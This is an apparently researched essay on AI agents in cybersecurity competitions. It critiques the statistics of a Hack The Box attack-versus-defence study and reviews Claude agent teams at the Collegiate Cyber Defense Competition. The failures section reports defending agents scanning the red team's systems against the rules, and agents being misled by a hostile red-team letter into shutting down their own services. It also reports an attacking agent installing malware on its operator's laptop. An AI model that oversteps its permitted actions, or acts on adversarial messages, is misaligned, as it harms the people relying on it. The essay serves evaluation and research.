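Defenders also lost points because their repairs often changed settings unrelated to the vulnerability, such as those for remote login, and the availability checks then failed. Balassone and colleagues took this as a sign that the agents had a limited understanding of the machine as a whole. A human administrator can make the same mistake, but the study has no human results on these machines, so readers can't tell whether people would have kept more points in the same 15 minutes.

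A larger problem is that Hack The Box does not publish a list of the vulnerabilities on each machine. When an attack failed, Balassone and colleagues sometimes could not tell whether the agent had missed the vulnerability, used the wrong method, been blocked by a successful patch or done nothing. In the defensive columns, a tick for detection means that a vulnerability appeared in the agent's log, but nobody could compare that log with a list of real ones. An agent that "fixed" harmless code might therefore have received credit for a patch. The four matches without any ticks are just as hard to interpret, since the agents may have missed obvious vulnerabilities or faced very difficult ones.

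The missing list also weakens the study's findings about particular types of vulnerability. Balassone and colleagues report that attackers never succeeded with SQL injection (slipping database commands into a website's input) and that defenders detected it every time, but this covers only four attempts and four detections. The study's detailed listing assigns the SQL injection weakness code to one match, Police, in which neither defender detected any vulnerability. Four detections out of four would fit the two Circus matches, which used the same machine. This is too little evidence to conclude that agents are generally bad at attacking databases or good at protecting them.

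### Costs and errors in the count

The recorded cost of running the model across the 23 matches was $194, an average of about $4.50 for each of the 43 team deployments with cost data. The other three deployments have no cost data, so the true total was somewhat higher.

Spending more did not obviously help. The most expensive deployment cost $11.87, in the Intertwined match, where the study recorded no achievements by either team. Team 1 achieved its full break-in at Jayne in a deployment that cost $3.58. In most matches the agents were active for 12 to 14 minutes, but in the first match, Darron, both teams were active for less than seven minutes.

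The study's count of machines is also wrong. Balassone and colleagues write that the matches covered 20 different machines, with three repeated, but their match table has 19, with four repeated. The match numbers run from 18865 to 18889 and skip 18869 and 18870, which might be other people's games or abandoned starts.

Balassone and colleagues also wrote a shorter version for AAAI 2026, a large AI conference. Underline (2026), which hosts conference talks, lists the presentation in Singapore on January 26. In that version they report seven user flags, but the match table has six. They also give each team 13 break-ins out of 46, when 13 is the total for both teams. These errors don't change who won any match, but the match table is the better source for anyone quoting the study's figures.

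The two versions also differ in wording. The longer paper presents its results as a counterpoint to the view that AI favors attackers, while the conference version says they "decisively challenge" it. Both rely on the same 23 matches, with one model, one operating system and a 15-minute limit. Both also recommend that defenders adopt CAI. Two of the seven authors work at Alias Robotics, whose product page, *CAI*, offers paid versions of the software alongside the free one. These ties are a reason to be more careful with the columns the authors filled in themselves, but not to dismiss the scores, which came from Hack The Box.

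Nobody can rerun the study as it was. Hack The Box has closed the arena, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists June 15, 2026 as the date Claude Sonnet 4 retired from Anthropic's own platforms. Partners such as Amazon set their own dates, so the model may have remained available longer elsewhere. A new study could use one of the four Sonnet models Anthropic has released since the matches, on machines with a known list of vulnerabilities, but it would test a different model in a different arena.

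## Testing whether agents patch better than they exploit

Availability points decided ten of the eleven matches that had a winner, so the final scores are poor evidence of whether agents attack or defend better. Balassone and colleagues compared success rates instead. Defending agents patched at least one vulnerability in 54% of team deployments, while attacking agents broke into the opponent's machine in 28%. People who cite the study as evidence that AI agents patch better than they exploit are relying on these two rates.

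The study's other main result is that, under stricter definitions of a successful defense, the difference between defenders and attackers is no longer statistically significant. Balassone and colleagues read this as rough equality, but the sample is too small to tell equality from a large gap. The first main result is also weaker than it sounds, because it depends heavily on a few machines that came up twice.

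### Four definitions of success

Every team deployment had one attacking agent and one defending agent, so the study has 46 attempts at each job. An attack succeeded if it gained initial access. For defense there are three measures, each stricter than the one before:

- patching, which requires the defender to repair at least one vulnerability on its own machine;
- operational defense, which also requires the team to keep all 200 availability points;
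- complete defense, which also requires that the opponent never broke in during the match.

The table gives the results, along with two related counts from the same study.

| Measure | Deployments, out of 46 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a vulnerability | 28 | 60.9% | 46.5% to 73.6% |
| Patching | 25 | 54.3% | 40.2% to 67.8% |
| Initial access | 13 | 28.3% | 17.3% to 42.5% |
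| Operational defense | 11 | 23.9% | 13.9% to 37.9% |
| Complete defense | 7 | 15.2% | 7.6% to 28.2% |
| Capturing the user flag | 6 | 13.0% | 6.1% to 25.7% |

The intervals are wide because 46 is a small sample. If the same agents had played thousands of matches on similar machines, their initial access rate could plausibly have settled anywhere between 17% and 43%.

Most of the drop from patching to operational defense comes from the strict availability rule, which disqualified a defender for one failed check, whatever the cause. Fourteen of the 25 defenders that patched something lost availability points, but so did seven of the 21 that patched nothing, so some of the fourteen would probably have lost points even without patching. Operational defense therefore depends on general care and some luck with the machine as well as the quality of the repair.

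The seven complete defenses came from only three machines: Uriel, Circus and Opera.

### Fisher's exact test

Balassone and colleagues used Fisher's exact test to check whether chance could explain the gap between 25 successful patches and 13 successful break-ins, each out of 46 attempts. If attacking and defending were equally likely to succeed, the 38 successes would split at least this unevenly about one time in 50 (p = 0.019). Researchers usually call a result significant when this probability is below 0.05.

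The same test gives p = 0.81 for initial access against operational defense (13 successes to 11) and p = 0.21 against complete defense (13 to 7). Differences of this size would often arise by chance.

Running three tests also makes a low p-value more likely to appear by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language-model evaluations, corrects for this with Holm's procedure, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons. Here that gives 0.058, just above the usual threshold. Balassone and colleagues say they finalized the analysis plan before collecting data, and patching against initial access was their primary hypothesis. This is a fair defense, since a single primary hypothesis doesn't need the correction. Still, the result is so close to the threshold that a small change in method can determine whether it is significant.

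### A patch is easier to score than a break-in

The patching measure has a much lower bar than the initial access measure. A defender only had to fix any one flaw. An attacker had to find a flaw it could reach from outside, build a working exploit and use it before the other team's defender fixed the flaw. The defender also started with an administrator login, which was a large advantage.

Defenders that detected something went on to patch something in 25 of 28 cases, so the patching rate mostly reflects how often they detected something. The study has no matching figure for attackers, such as how often one found a vulnerability but could not exploit it. Without that figure, we can't tell whether the agents were better at patching vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, or whether defenders had an easier time finding them.

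It is also unclear how many of the patches worked. *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark for defensive agents, notes that "defensive success is not self-certifying." A captured flag proves that an attack worked, but a patch is proven only when a later attack on it fails. In these matches, the only such test was the opponent's attacker, which may never have found the patched flaw.

The agents patched something on 54% of the machines in the match table, but that figure is a poor measure of how many they made safe. Opponents broke into eight of the 25 machines whose defenders had patched something (32%) and five of the 21 whose defenders had patched nothing (24%). This doesn't mean that patching did harm, because obvious holes are easy for both defenders and attackers to find, and some patches came too late, as Team 2's did in the first Opera match.

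Complete defense requires that no opponent got in, but an opponent can fail for reasons unrelated to the defender's patches. Attackers failed to break into 33 of the 46 machines, and in 16 of those cases the defender had patched nothing. Weak attackers may also explain some complete defenses. On Circus, for example, all four defenders patched something and all four attackers failed, but the match table doesn't show whether the patches stopped them. The first Opera match is the only one where the printed logs show a defender watching attacks fail against its patches.

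The complete-defense rate also depends on how well the attackers do, so comparing it with the attack rate partly compares the attackers with themselves. Every break-in counts as a success for one team's attacker and rules out a complete defense by the other team's defender. If Balassone and colleagues had used a stronger model for the attackers alone, initial access would probably have risen and complete defense fallen, even with the same patches.

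Finally, the stricter measures are stricter only for defenders. Defenders had to repair a flaw, keep every service up and keep the opponent out, while attackers still got full credit for a foothold that led to nothing. If attackers also had to take the user flag, their successes would fall from 13 to six, compared with seven complete defenses and 11 operational ones. Either side can therefore come out ahead, depending on how success is defined for each.

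### Counting by match and by machine

Fisher's test treats the 92 attempts as independent, as if each took place on its own machine. Balassone and colleagues acknowledge that the observations are paired, but argue that ignoring this is conservative because a paired analysis would only strengthen their result. They are right about one kind of pairing, but accounting for another kind would weaken the result.

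The first kind is the pairing of an attacker and a defender on the same team. In eight deployments the team both patched and broke in, and in 16 it did neither, so these 24 don't help decide which job went better. In the remaining 22, the team patched but didn't break in 17 times, and broke in but didn't patch five times. If the two outcomes were equally likely, a split at least this uneven in either direction would happen about 1.7% of the time. That is slightly stronger evidence than Fisher's test gave.

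But the two teams in a match also shared a machine. If it had a flaw that Claude Sonnet 4 found easy to spot, both defenders would probably spot it, because both ran the same model with the same instructions. In the match table, both teams patched something in nine matches, neither did in seven, and only one did in the other seven. The teams therefore had the same result in 16 of 23 matches, while independent teams with the same patching rate would have agreed in about 12. This means the second team's result adds less information than an independent observation would.

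This problem is familiar from testing language models, where a benchmark may include several questions about the same passage. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends using paired comparisons and grouping related items before calculating the uncertainty. *evalci* does the same grouping for repeated samples and warns that treating them as independent understates the error.

Grouping by match means subtracting each match's break-ins from its patches. There were more patches in 10 matches, more break-ins in four, and equal numbers in nine. A sign test, which repeats the coin-toss calculation with the 14 unequal matches as tosses, gives p = 0.18. The test ignores the size of each lead, which matters here because patches led by two in six matches and break-ins never led by more than one.

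A sign-flip test takes into account the size of the lead in each match. Across all the matches, patches outnumbered break-ins by 12. If a coin toss decided which side led each match, with the size of the lead unchanged, a total lead of 12 or more in either direction would occur about 4.9% of the time. The result is still significant at the usual 5% level, but only barely.

Four machines appeared in two matches each, so the next step is to group by machine.

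| Unit | Patches ahead | Break-ins ahead | p, counting leads only | p, counting their size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team deployment | 17 | 5 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Match | 10 | 4 | 0.18 | 0.049 |
| Machine | 7 | 4 | 0.55 | 0.13 |

The evidence weakens with each step, partly because small samples rarely produce significant results. With only 11 machines showing a difference, a sign test needs a split of at least 10 to 1 for the p-value to fall below 0.05. The last row therefore shows that 19 machines are too few to support a firm claim about machines in general, not that patching and breaking in were equally common.

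The whole difference between patching and exploiting comes from the four machines that came up twice (Circus, Illogical, Juggler and Opera), where agents patched in 14 deployments and broke in twice. On the 15 machines that came up once, they patched in 11 deployments and broke in 11 times. On Circus, Illogical and Opera, all 12 defending agents patched something, and only one of the 12 attackers got in.

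The study's main results could have been quite different with another random draw of machines. Dropping the second match on each of the four machines leaves 38 deployments, with 18 patches and 13 break-ins, and Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.35.

Correcting for this can go too far, because the repeated matches are real data and a small table can always be sliced in a way that makes a result disappear. Patches still outnumber break-ins in most ways of counting, so the agents probably did patch more often than they broke in, though the size of the difference is very uncertain. Because patches were much easier to score, even a solid difference would not show that the agents were better at defending.

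### Why the stricter results do not show equality

Balassone and colleagues describe their stricter comparisons as showing "near-parity under pressure". That conclusion doesn't follow from a high p-value, which means only that chance could easily explain the observed difference. The true difference could still be large, because a small study can easily miss it.

Initial access was 4.3 percentage points more common than operational defense, with a confidence interval from -13.6 to +22.3. The data are compatible with defenders being almost 14 points better, attackers being 22 points better, or anything in between. For complete defense, the estimate is 13 points in the attackers' favor, with an interval from -3.6 to +29.7. Most of that range favors attackers, so it is odd to call the result parity, although the way complete defense works already tilts the comparison toward them. Both intervals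 also assume that teams are independent, so accurate intervals would probably be wider.

How large would a study need to be to settle the matter? A standard formula gives the number of attempts needed on each side to detect a difference between two success rates, *p* and *q*:

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The 7.85 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which are the usual choices and the ones *evalci* uses as its example. For initial access at 28.3% and operational defense at 23.9%, the bracket is about 0.385 and the squared difference is about 0.0019, which gives about 1,600. The result is sensitive to rounding when the rates are this close, so rates of exactly 28% and 24% would give nearly 1,900.

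Reliably detecting the difference between the 28.3% rate for initial access and the 15.2% rate for complete defense would take about 150 deployments. Comparing initial access with patching would take about 52, so the study's 46 deployments were nearly enough for its main comparison but far too few to compare initial access with operational defense.

These figures assume that every deployment is independent. If the two teams in a match always got the same result, each match would count as one observation, and the 1,600 would double. Repeated machines would raise it further.

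The hard part of running 1,600 deployments would be finding hundreds of different machines, not paying for the model. Hack The Box's pool supplied only 19 in 23 matches, and the study ended when the arena closed. Each deployment supplies one attack and one defense. Running 1,600 of them would take 800 matches, or 200 hours of play, and the model would cost roughly $7,200 at the study's average of about $4.50 per deployment.

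A researcher who wanted to show that the two success rates are equal would do better to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, say 10 percentage points, and then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. If both rates are about 26%, this would take roughly 330 independent deployments, seven times as many as Balassone and colleagues had but still a realistic number.

### Do the matches count against attacker advantage?

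Balassone and colleagues offer two interpretations of their results. The bolder one is that the design of language models suits defenders. On this view, a model's attention mechanism, which relates every part of a text to every other part, should make it good at spotting suspicious patterns. Because models generate text by favoring likely continuations, they should also be better at judging code conservatively than at inventing unusual attacks.

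The study has no experiment that tests this explanation. Attacking also relies largely on recognition. The agent that took full control of Jayne succeeded because it noticed a password in a list of old commands and a program with excessive privileges, and neither step required much invention. Repairing code also requires generating text. A simpler explanation for the defender's higher success rate is that it had a login and access to the source code. A match in which the attacker also received the source code would help distinguish between the two explanations.

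The more modest interpretation is that AI gives attackers no inherent advantage. Balassone and colleagues present this as a reply to what they call marginal-risk modeling and position analyses. They cite two sources, but the second is the web page for the first. That work, *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025), defines marginal risk as the new or increased threat that AI adds beyond traditional methods of attack. It surveys published research, benchmarks and reported incidents, and predicts that AI will probably benefit attackers more than defenders in the short term.

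Guo and colleagues expected the balance to shift toward defenders eventually, as AI developers gave them early access to new models, automated repair improved, and mathematical proofs of correctness made more software secure from the start. They did not say that attackers' advantage was inherent, so evidence that it isn't permanent is not evidence against their prediction.

Their case for a short-term advantage has several parts, and the matches bear on each differently.

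The first is that defensive tools also help attackers, because software that finds vulnerabilities for someone to repair also finds them for someone to exploit. The Hack The Box matches can't be evidence against this, since the same model and the same CAI software ran both sides. If anything, they illustrate it, because CAI is open source and attackers can download it too.

The second is that an attacker whose attempt fails loses little and can try again, while a bad repair can take down a service that people depend on. The matches reproduced some of this, since defenders lost availability points when their changes broke something and attackers had no comparable penalty. Over half of the defenders that patched something also lost availability points, which fits Guo and colleagues' argument quite well.

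Their third point is that patches take a long time to reach the machines that need them. Organizations have to test a patch, resolve conflicts with other software and install it everywhere. Guo and colleagues cite an average of 471 days for hospital systems. A defending agent on Hack The Box only had to edit a file and restart a service. Balassone and colleagues acknowledge this difference and consider it a strength, because it isolates how hard each role is under equal conditions. They are right that it does, but if slow installation is a main source of the attackers' advantage, an experiment that removes it can't show that the advantage doesn't exist.

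The last part is scale. Attackers can aim at thousands of targets and profit from a few successes, while a defender has to keep every one of its own machines safe. Here a simple calculation shows why equal success rates are compatible with a large advantage for attackers. An attacker that gets into 28.3% of machines, and tries ten similar ones independently, has a 96% chance of getting into at least one. (Most real targets are much harder than training machines that someone built to be vulnerable, so the 28.3% itself would not carry over.)

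*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes a similar argument from economics, that AI agents needn't be expert hackers because cheap attempts pay off even if most fail. In the matches, the model cost roughly $16 per break-in, after allowing for deployments without cost data and including all spending on the defending agents.

Guo and colleagues also suggest that attackers and defenders may find different flaws in the same software, because AI systems search partly at random. A defender could then patch flaws other than the one the attacker uses. This could explain the eight break-ins on machines whose defenders had patched something, but the right patch may also have come too late, and the match table does not include the times needed to distinguish the two explanations. Those times would also help test Balassone and colleagues' argument that defenders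 often dealt with exploitable inputs faster than attackers completed their attacks. They report no measurements of this and recommend that future studies make them.

The two groups disagree because they mean different things by "advantage". Balassone and colleagues measured how often an agent succeeds at a task on one machine in 15 minutes. Guo and colleagues were predicting who benefits once everybody has the technology, which also depends on how many targets an attacker can try, how quickly organizations install repairs and which side can tolerate mistakes. Balassone and colleagues accept that their results may not apply outside this setting, and that legacy systems may still favor attackers. Yet they conclude that claims of inherent attacker advantage "remain empirically unsubstantiated", though a study of this design could not have tested those claims.

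Expert opinion has not settled either. In *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), the National Academies, a US scientific advisory body, largely agree with Guo and colleagues. They expect AI to favor attackers in the near term, because it can speed up finding and exploiting flaws more easily than careful repair across many teams, but say the balance may later move toward defenders. They also note that no frameworks for evaluating these capabilities are widely accepted.

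The think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) concluded instead that AI had so far helped defenders on balance. It lists the rising cost of running the most capable models among the developments that could reverse this, since it may favor rich attackers who concentrate on a few valuable targets. The Hack The Box matches could not have shown such an effect, because both teams had the same model, the same 15 minutes and one machine each.

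## Judging agent defenders against student teams and human attackers

The agents on Hack The Box played copies of themselves, so their matches can't show how an agent defender compares with a person. The Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC), an American college series, offers some evidence because Anthropic has entered teams of Claude agents alongside the student blue teams. In the four events with known placings, two in 2025 and two in 2026, Claude neither won nor came last.

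The accounts come from people with different stakes, and the main source for 2025 is Anthropic, which makes the model. It described its entries in August 2025, and Keane Lucas, one of its researchers, gave a talk about them at DEF CON that month. Anthropic seems to have published nothing similar about 2026. The index of its red-team blog, whose newest article dates from June 2026, includes the 2025 account but no article on the later entries.

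The 2026 results come from Qweary, who was on the red team at both events, and from The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report from the national final. Qweary had built attack software on Claude and persuaded Anthropic to pay for much of the red team's use of it.

| Event | Length | Claude's place | Other teams beaten | Whose account |
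|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western qualifier, February 8, 2025 | 8 hours | 10th of 28 | 18 of 27 | Anthropic (company) |
| Western regional, March 2025 | 16 hours over two days | 6th of 9 | 3 of 8 | Anthropic (company) |
| Western regional, March 27–28, 2026 | Two days | 5th of 9 | 4 of 8 | Qweary (red team) |
| National final, April 24–25, 2026 | 16 hours over two days | 7th of 11 | 4 of 10 | The Star (press), Qweary (red team) |

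Anthropic also had two agent teams at the 2026 Western qualifier, according to Qweary, who gives no result for either.

Only the top two teams at the 2026 Western regional could advance to the national final. Claude came fifth but played in the final because Anthropic had arranged a place for it.

Dakota State University's *DSU wins National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition title* (2026) lists only ten teams in the final and does not mention the AI team. NCCDC's *Rules and Requirements* (2025) probably explains the omission, since it requires competitors to be full-time students and leaves "exhibition teams" out of the rankings. If Claude played as an exhibition team, "7th of 11" is where its score would have placed it, not an official rank.

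More than 200 colleges took part in the 2025 season, according to UTSA's *University of California, Irvine wins Alamo Cup*, and ten reached the final. If 2026 was similar, the four student teams that finished behind Claude in that year's final were among the best in the country.

### What the score counts

Teams earn points by keeping services running and by completing injects (business tasks). They lose points when services stay down too long, when they ask the organizers to rescue a machine, and when the red team breaks in. NCCDC lets a team recover some of the points lost to a break-in by submitting an incident report that correctly describes the attack.

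The national rulebook doesn't set weights for these parts. NECCDL's *2026 Season Regional Blue Team Packet* (2026) gives services and injects equal weight in the Northeast. The Western region might not use the same weights, but the Northeast's are enough to show how little a total score reveals.

Suppose 1,000 points are available, split evenly between service checks and injects. Team A passes 80% of its service checks (400 points), completes 40% of its injects (200) and loses 150 points to attackers. Team B passes half of its checks (250), completes 80% of its injects (400) and loses 200. Both teams finish with 450 points, though Team A is much better at running a network under attack.

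A team can also lose points by damaging its own machines. In the Northeast, a team that asks the organizers to rebuild a server loses 30 points from its score for services. The penalty for each further request is 30 points multiplied by the next number in the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5), so a team that made five requests would lose 360 points.

CCDC teams earn no points for exploiting anything. Under the national rules, a team that attacks a system outside its own network faces immediate disqualification. CCDC placings therefore can't support or refute the claim that agents patch better than they exploit. They don't measure patching cleanly either, since a team can leave a vulnerability open and keep its points by restoring the service after every break-in. Nobody has published a count of the vulnerabilities that Claude repaired at any of these events.

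### Uptime and injects in the 2026 regional

At the 2026 Western regional, 30 to 40 Claude agents defended alongside eight student teams. Qweary gives the only breakdown of a Claude score, and the score is uneven. The agents kept fewer services running and lost more points to the red team than most of the student teams did.

Qweary believes the agents submitted more answers to injects than all eight student teams combined. The organizers judged over half of those answers nonsensical, invented or incomplete.

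The first half of that claim is hard to reconcile with the setup, because every team received the same injects. If there were 40, the agents would give 40 answers by answering each one once. The student teams would have a lower combined total only if they averaged fewer than five answers each, which is very few for a regional final. Perhaps the agents answered many of the tasks several times, or perhaps Qweary's impression is wrong. Either way, the number of answers is a poor measure of how many tasks the agents completed.

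Still, the good answers must have earned the agents points, because a team that trails most of its rivals on uptime and on losses to attackers can only finish ahead of half of them by scoring elsewhere. That leaves the injects and perhaps the incident reports. Fifth place therefore probably overstates the agents' skill as defenders. It partly reflects written work, so it doesn't prove that AI can hold a network against professional attackers.

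This differs from what Anthropic reported a year earlier, when Claude kept its services up through attacks that hurt the human teams' services more. Anthropic doesn't say whether that was at the qualifier or the regional. The red team went easier on Claude at the qualifier, which would explain the difference if Anthropic meant that event.

### What moved the placings

Anthropic describes the 2025 qualifier as a preliminary experiment in which the attackers targeted Claude less aggressively than they targeted the students. Claude's tenth place out of 28 in that round is its best result relative to the field, but it deserves the least weight because of the lighter attack.

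Claude also had less to defend. In the 2025 regional, human teams had to protect physical equipment such as vulnerable security cameras, which Anthropic could not reproduce for its agents. *WRCCDC Regionals Writeup* (moonpiedumplings, 2025), a student competitor's account, describes a network with two physical environments and a cloud one. A year later the agents had no camera, thermal printer or control panel for a simulated hydroelectric plant. Attackers spent part of the second day setting off the lights and sirens on the students' panels, and some teams unplugged theirs and accepted the lost points. The agents did not face these attacks, although a missing device can also cost points. One inject required each team to print a message on its thermal printer, and the agents had to use an ordinary printer.

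National rules limit a student team to eight people on the network at a time, while Claude's team at the final had as many as 32 agents. An agent is not the equal of a student, but 32 agents can cover more machines at once than eight students, who have to choose which machines to work on.

The agents also depended on remote computing. NCCDC's rules bar students from using online resources that cost money, or tools they have written that rely on cloud processing outside the competition. A team of Claude agents can hardly run without either. Regional organizers can vary the rules, and those of the Western regional evidently did, because Anthropic gave each student team there $100 of Claude use.

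Some student teams in 2026 used AI themselves, so they were not an AI-free baseline. NECCDL's *Regionals Debrief* (2026) includes a section on blue teams' use of AI in the Northeast. According to Qweary, an attacker at the Western regional obtained every conversation the student teams had with Claude. At that event, at least, the comparison was between agents working alone and students with some help from the same model.

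Other conditions hurt Claude. In the 2025 qualifier, Anthropic's researchers accidentally gave it an outdated version of the tool it used to run commands. By the regional, Claude had a better tool that showed it something closer to what a person would see. In 2026, Qweary gave the agents attention that no student team got, studying the weaknesses of agent defenders beforehand and designing the attack software's final report to include a section on how the AI team behaved.

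At the regional, red-team members could attack any team. At the national final, organizers assigned two to four of them to each blue team, and attacks on other teams were very rare, according to Qweary's *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals* (2026). The Star names two people who attacked the Claude team. Qweary was in a group of four assigned to the team that finished sixth, one place above Claude. That team represented UT San Antonio, which runs the competition, as the university's *Students from the College of AI, Cyber and Computing identify strengths* (2026) confirms.

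Claude and the team just above it faced different attackers, who varied in number and skill. Qweary says the sixth-placed team had under 1,000 points from services, while its attackers had over 2,500 points' worth of accepted reports. There are no such figures for Claude, so nobody can tell whether it was the stronger defender facing tougher attackers or the weaker defender facing easier ones.

### How much one placing can show

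Claude beat four of ten finalist-level student teams in 2026. If the ten comparisons were independent, the 95% interval for its win rate against such teams would be about 17% to 69%. The real uncertainty is larger because all ten comparisons use the same Claude score, so one bad hour would hurt its result against every team.

Student results also vary from year to year. The University of California, Irvine won the national title in 2025. It reached the final again in 2026 (Western Washington University, 2026) but finished outside the top three. Its roster may have changed, but AI teams' rosters also change between years.

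This is also why the move from sixth of nine to fifth of nine between the two Western regionals means very little. The organizers built their largest network of the season for the 2026 event and nearly doubled the number of scored services compared with earlier invitationals. The students, attackers and model were also different. Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* reports that Anthropic's best available model in spring 2025 was Sonnet 3.7, whereas the 2026 agents signed a message "Claude (Anthropic Opus)".

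A placing can still show that something is possible. In the 2026 final, agents ran a company network for 16 hours with little help from Anthropic's staff while professionals attacked it, and they outscored four good student teams. That result is hard to explain by luck or leniency alone. Four events are too few, however, to measure how much better or worse the agents are than a typical team.

### Failures under pressure

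How agents fail at CCDC is more useful to know than where they finish. Most of these failures could not have happened in a 15-minute match.

At the 2025 regional, Claude never managed to log in to one server because the server played an animation of an aquarium to anyone who connected. The animation reached Claude as text, frame after frame, and filled its context window, the limited amount of text a model can hold at once. The software around the model then automatically summarized the session and handed the summary to a new instance of Claude, which no longer had the goal of logging in. Lucas told Axios that a person could have stopped the animation with a single key combination.

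This is poor evidence about Claude's knowledge of security but better evidence about the software, since Anthropic had already improved the command tool by then and the fish still got through. *BlueSTAR* (2026), which describes a defensive system tested on live networks, reports a similar problem. It concludes that raw security logs are too large and noisy for a language model to reason over directly, so other software must first extract the signs of an attack.

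Anthropic had Claude write its progress to a file whenever its context window was nearly full, so that it could continue from the summary. This generally worked, but during the 2025 qualifier Claude eventually drifted into what Anthropic calls quasi-philosophical rumination and stopped doing useful work. According to the abstract of the DEF CON talk *Claude--Climbing a CTF Scoreboard Near You* (Lucas, 2025), this happened when Claude was "overwhelmed". But in its own account, Anthropic says it doesn't entirely understand the behavior, and compares it to odd behavior in other long sessions, including a month-long experiment in which Claude ran a small shop.

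An eight-hour event was long enough for this to happen. Anthropic doesn't report how much time Claude lost, and Claude was using the outdated tool that day, so it's unclear from this incident how often a properly equipped agent would do the same. Nobody has reported a similar incident from 2026.

On the second day of the 2026 regional, the inject about printing a message led the agents to print a boastful letter to the red team ("I do not sleep. I do not take breaks.") that listed the intrusions they had found. According to Qweary, the letter gave the wrong address for the attackers' control server, and one of the hidden accounts the agents boasted of finding was a decoy Qweary had planted.

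The red team replied that the address was wrong, without giving the right one, and suggested that the agents look more closely at some of their own services and files. Shortly afterwards, another attacker took down the defending team's router. When the connection returned, the agents began to restore services and then started switching them off again, apparently convinced that the red team had compromised them. They eventually corrected this, but they lost a good deal of time and many services came back slowly.

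Qweary thinks this shows that hostile messages can make an agent act against its own interests. That is the most likely explanation, but the router failed at nearly the same moment, and agents resuming work after an outage might have overreacted anyway. Their suspicion was reasonable in general, since the red team had left hidden access on the machines, but they chose the wrong remedy. The defenders on Hack The Box made a milder version of the same mistake when their repairs broke working services.

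**Probing the attackers.** The agents also began to scan the red team's control systems, which is against the rules. Qweary reported it and the organizers spoke to the team. If the organizers had applied the national rule strictly, Claude would have received no placing, and they might have treated a student team less leniently. It isn't clear whether the agents disobeyed the rules or the people who set them up failed to provide the rules in a form they could follow. In the second case, a company that deploys a defensive agent would have to write down the same limits.

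Students, like agents, get fooled and break their own servers. At the national final, one team gave a username and password to attackers who were posing as organizers in a chat, according to Qweary. The organizers of the 2026 Northeast regional handled 27 tickets for rebuilding or troubleshooting machines and seven for lockouts. The fish and the rumination seem peculiar to agents, and both come from how a language model handles a long task.

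### Attackers who used agents

Human attackers using agents targeted the all-agent team at the national final. David Cowen and Evan Anderson, two experienced security professionals, had Claude Code organize and carry out much of their attack, and it sometimes kept working while they were out getting food. While Cowen was at lunch, one of his agents got into a machine on which a blue team had just installed new software, then shared the access with the other agents. Cowen and Anderson still kept the agents on specific tasks and watched for serious errors, and Cowen told a reporter that the agents are only as good as the people using them.

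There was some reason to watch the agents. One run by Dan Borges, who attacked one of the student teams, installed malicious software on his own laptop to study it. Other attackers had trouble getting their agents to act at all. Qweary reports that agents on several red-team groups repeatedly refused to touch a simulated water plant, and that Anthropic flagged Qweary's account for a possible breach of its terms on the first night but cleared it by morning. Attackers' results with a commercial model therefore depend partly on the vendor's safeguards, which a criminal using a different model might not face.

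Seventh place in the final doesn't show whether Claude is better at attack or defense. Cowen and Anderson did not attack a student team with the same tools, and no comparable pair attacked Claude's team without agents, so there is no baseline for their result. Two experts also steered the attacking agents, while the defending agents worked mostly alone, so any gap between the sides might reflect the difference in supervision.

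The 2026 regional was a little closer to an experiment, because four of the eight student volunteers on the red team used Qweary's Swarnam and four did not. Qweary calls the difference in output immense and says that everyone who used or watched the software agreed. Qweary's own successful findings rose from five or ten in a whole earlier event to more than 30 on the first day.

Several things spoil the comparison:

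- Qweary doesn't say how the students ended up in each group, so the keener or more skilled ones may have chosen the software.
- There is no published tally for either group, only an impression from the person who wrote the software.
- Qweary spent much of the first day helping students set it up, and some of them later fell back on other methods or their own accounts, so the groups did not stay separate.
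- After the first day, an organizer told the red team to stop submitting findings unless they were new or especially damaging, which would hide any later difference.

Qweary's personal improvement is more convincing because it is so large. But the two totals come from different networks, and Qweary had also gained experience during the season. One earlier event had 45 blue teams and at most 12 attackers, so the attackers had plenty of targets.

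*BlueSTAR* is a useful example of a controlled comparison. It tested a defender with fixed rules on live networks, with and without a language model. The version with the model contained attacks that the rules alone could not, and did no worse on the attacks that the rules could handle. The model was the only planned difference, so the improvement can be attributed to it. The test did not include human defenders, so it doesn't show how such a system would place against students.

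Data for a better analysis of the regional may exist. Anthropic logged the Claude accounts it sponsored on both sides to see how they affected the event. It could compare the student attackers' records with the organizers' list of successful break-ins, but it has not published such a comparison.

### Anthropic's forecast for defenders

Anthropic inferred from its 2025 entries that defenders have a harder time than attackers, at least in the near term. It reasoned that AI can automate and speed up simpler attacks, and that an attacker has to succeed only once while a defender has to succeed every time. It also expected long sessions and limited memory to hold back fully automated defense, since defending a network requires persistence.

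So far, the evidence best supports the prediction about persistence. Uptime was the weak part of Claude's score at the 2026 regional, and the worst reported lapse was a loss of judgment on the second day. The idea that AI speeds up simple attacks also fits the red-team members' accounts, which are most of the evidence for it.

Under CCDC scoring, a defender can be breached many times and do well by noticing quickly and rebuilding, so the saying about succeeding only once fits the competition rather badly. Qweary's group took control of the sixth-placed team's central login system within 15 minutes of the start and still had access to its network at the end, but the team finished ahead of Claude and four other student teams. It kept recovering from outages, and it was the only team that stayed up when the red team set off an attack on every blue team at once.

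A real company might fare worse. The same attackers copied 165 employee records with Social Security numbers. The students lost some points for this, but no recovery work could undo such a theft. Anthropic's saying is therefore truer of secrets than of services, and CCDC mostly scores services and paperwork.

The larger difficulty is that testing whether something is "harder", as forecast, requires comparing the losses of the same kind of defenders against attackers with agents and attackers without them. In 2026 both sides used agents, and there are no published uptime figures from earlier seasons. The results are compatible with Anthropic's view, and also with the possibility that agents help both sides equally and Claude's team wasn't very good yet.

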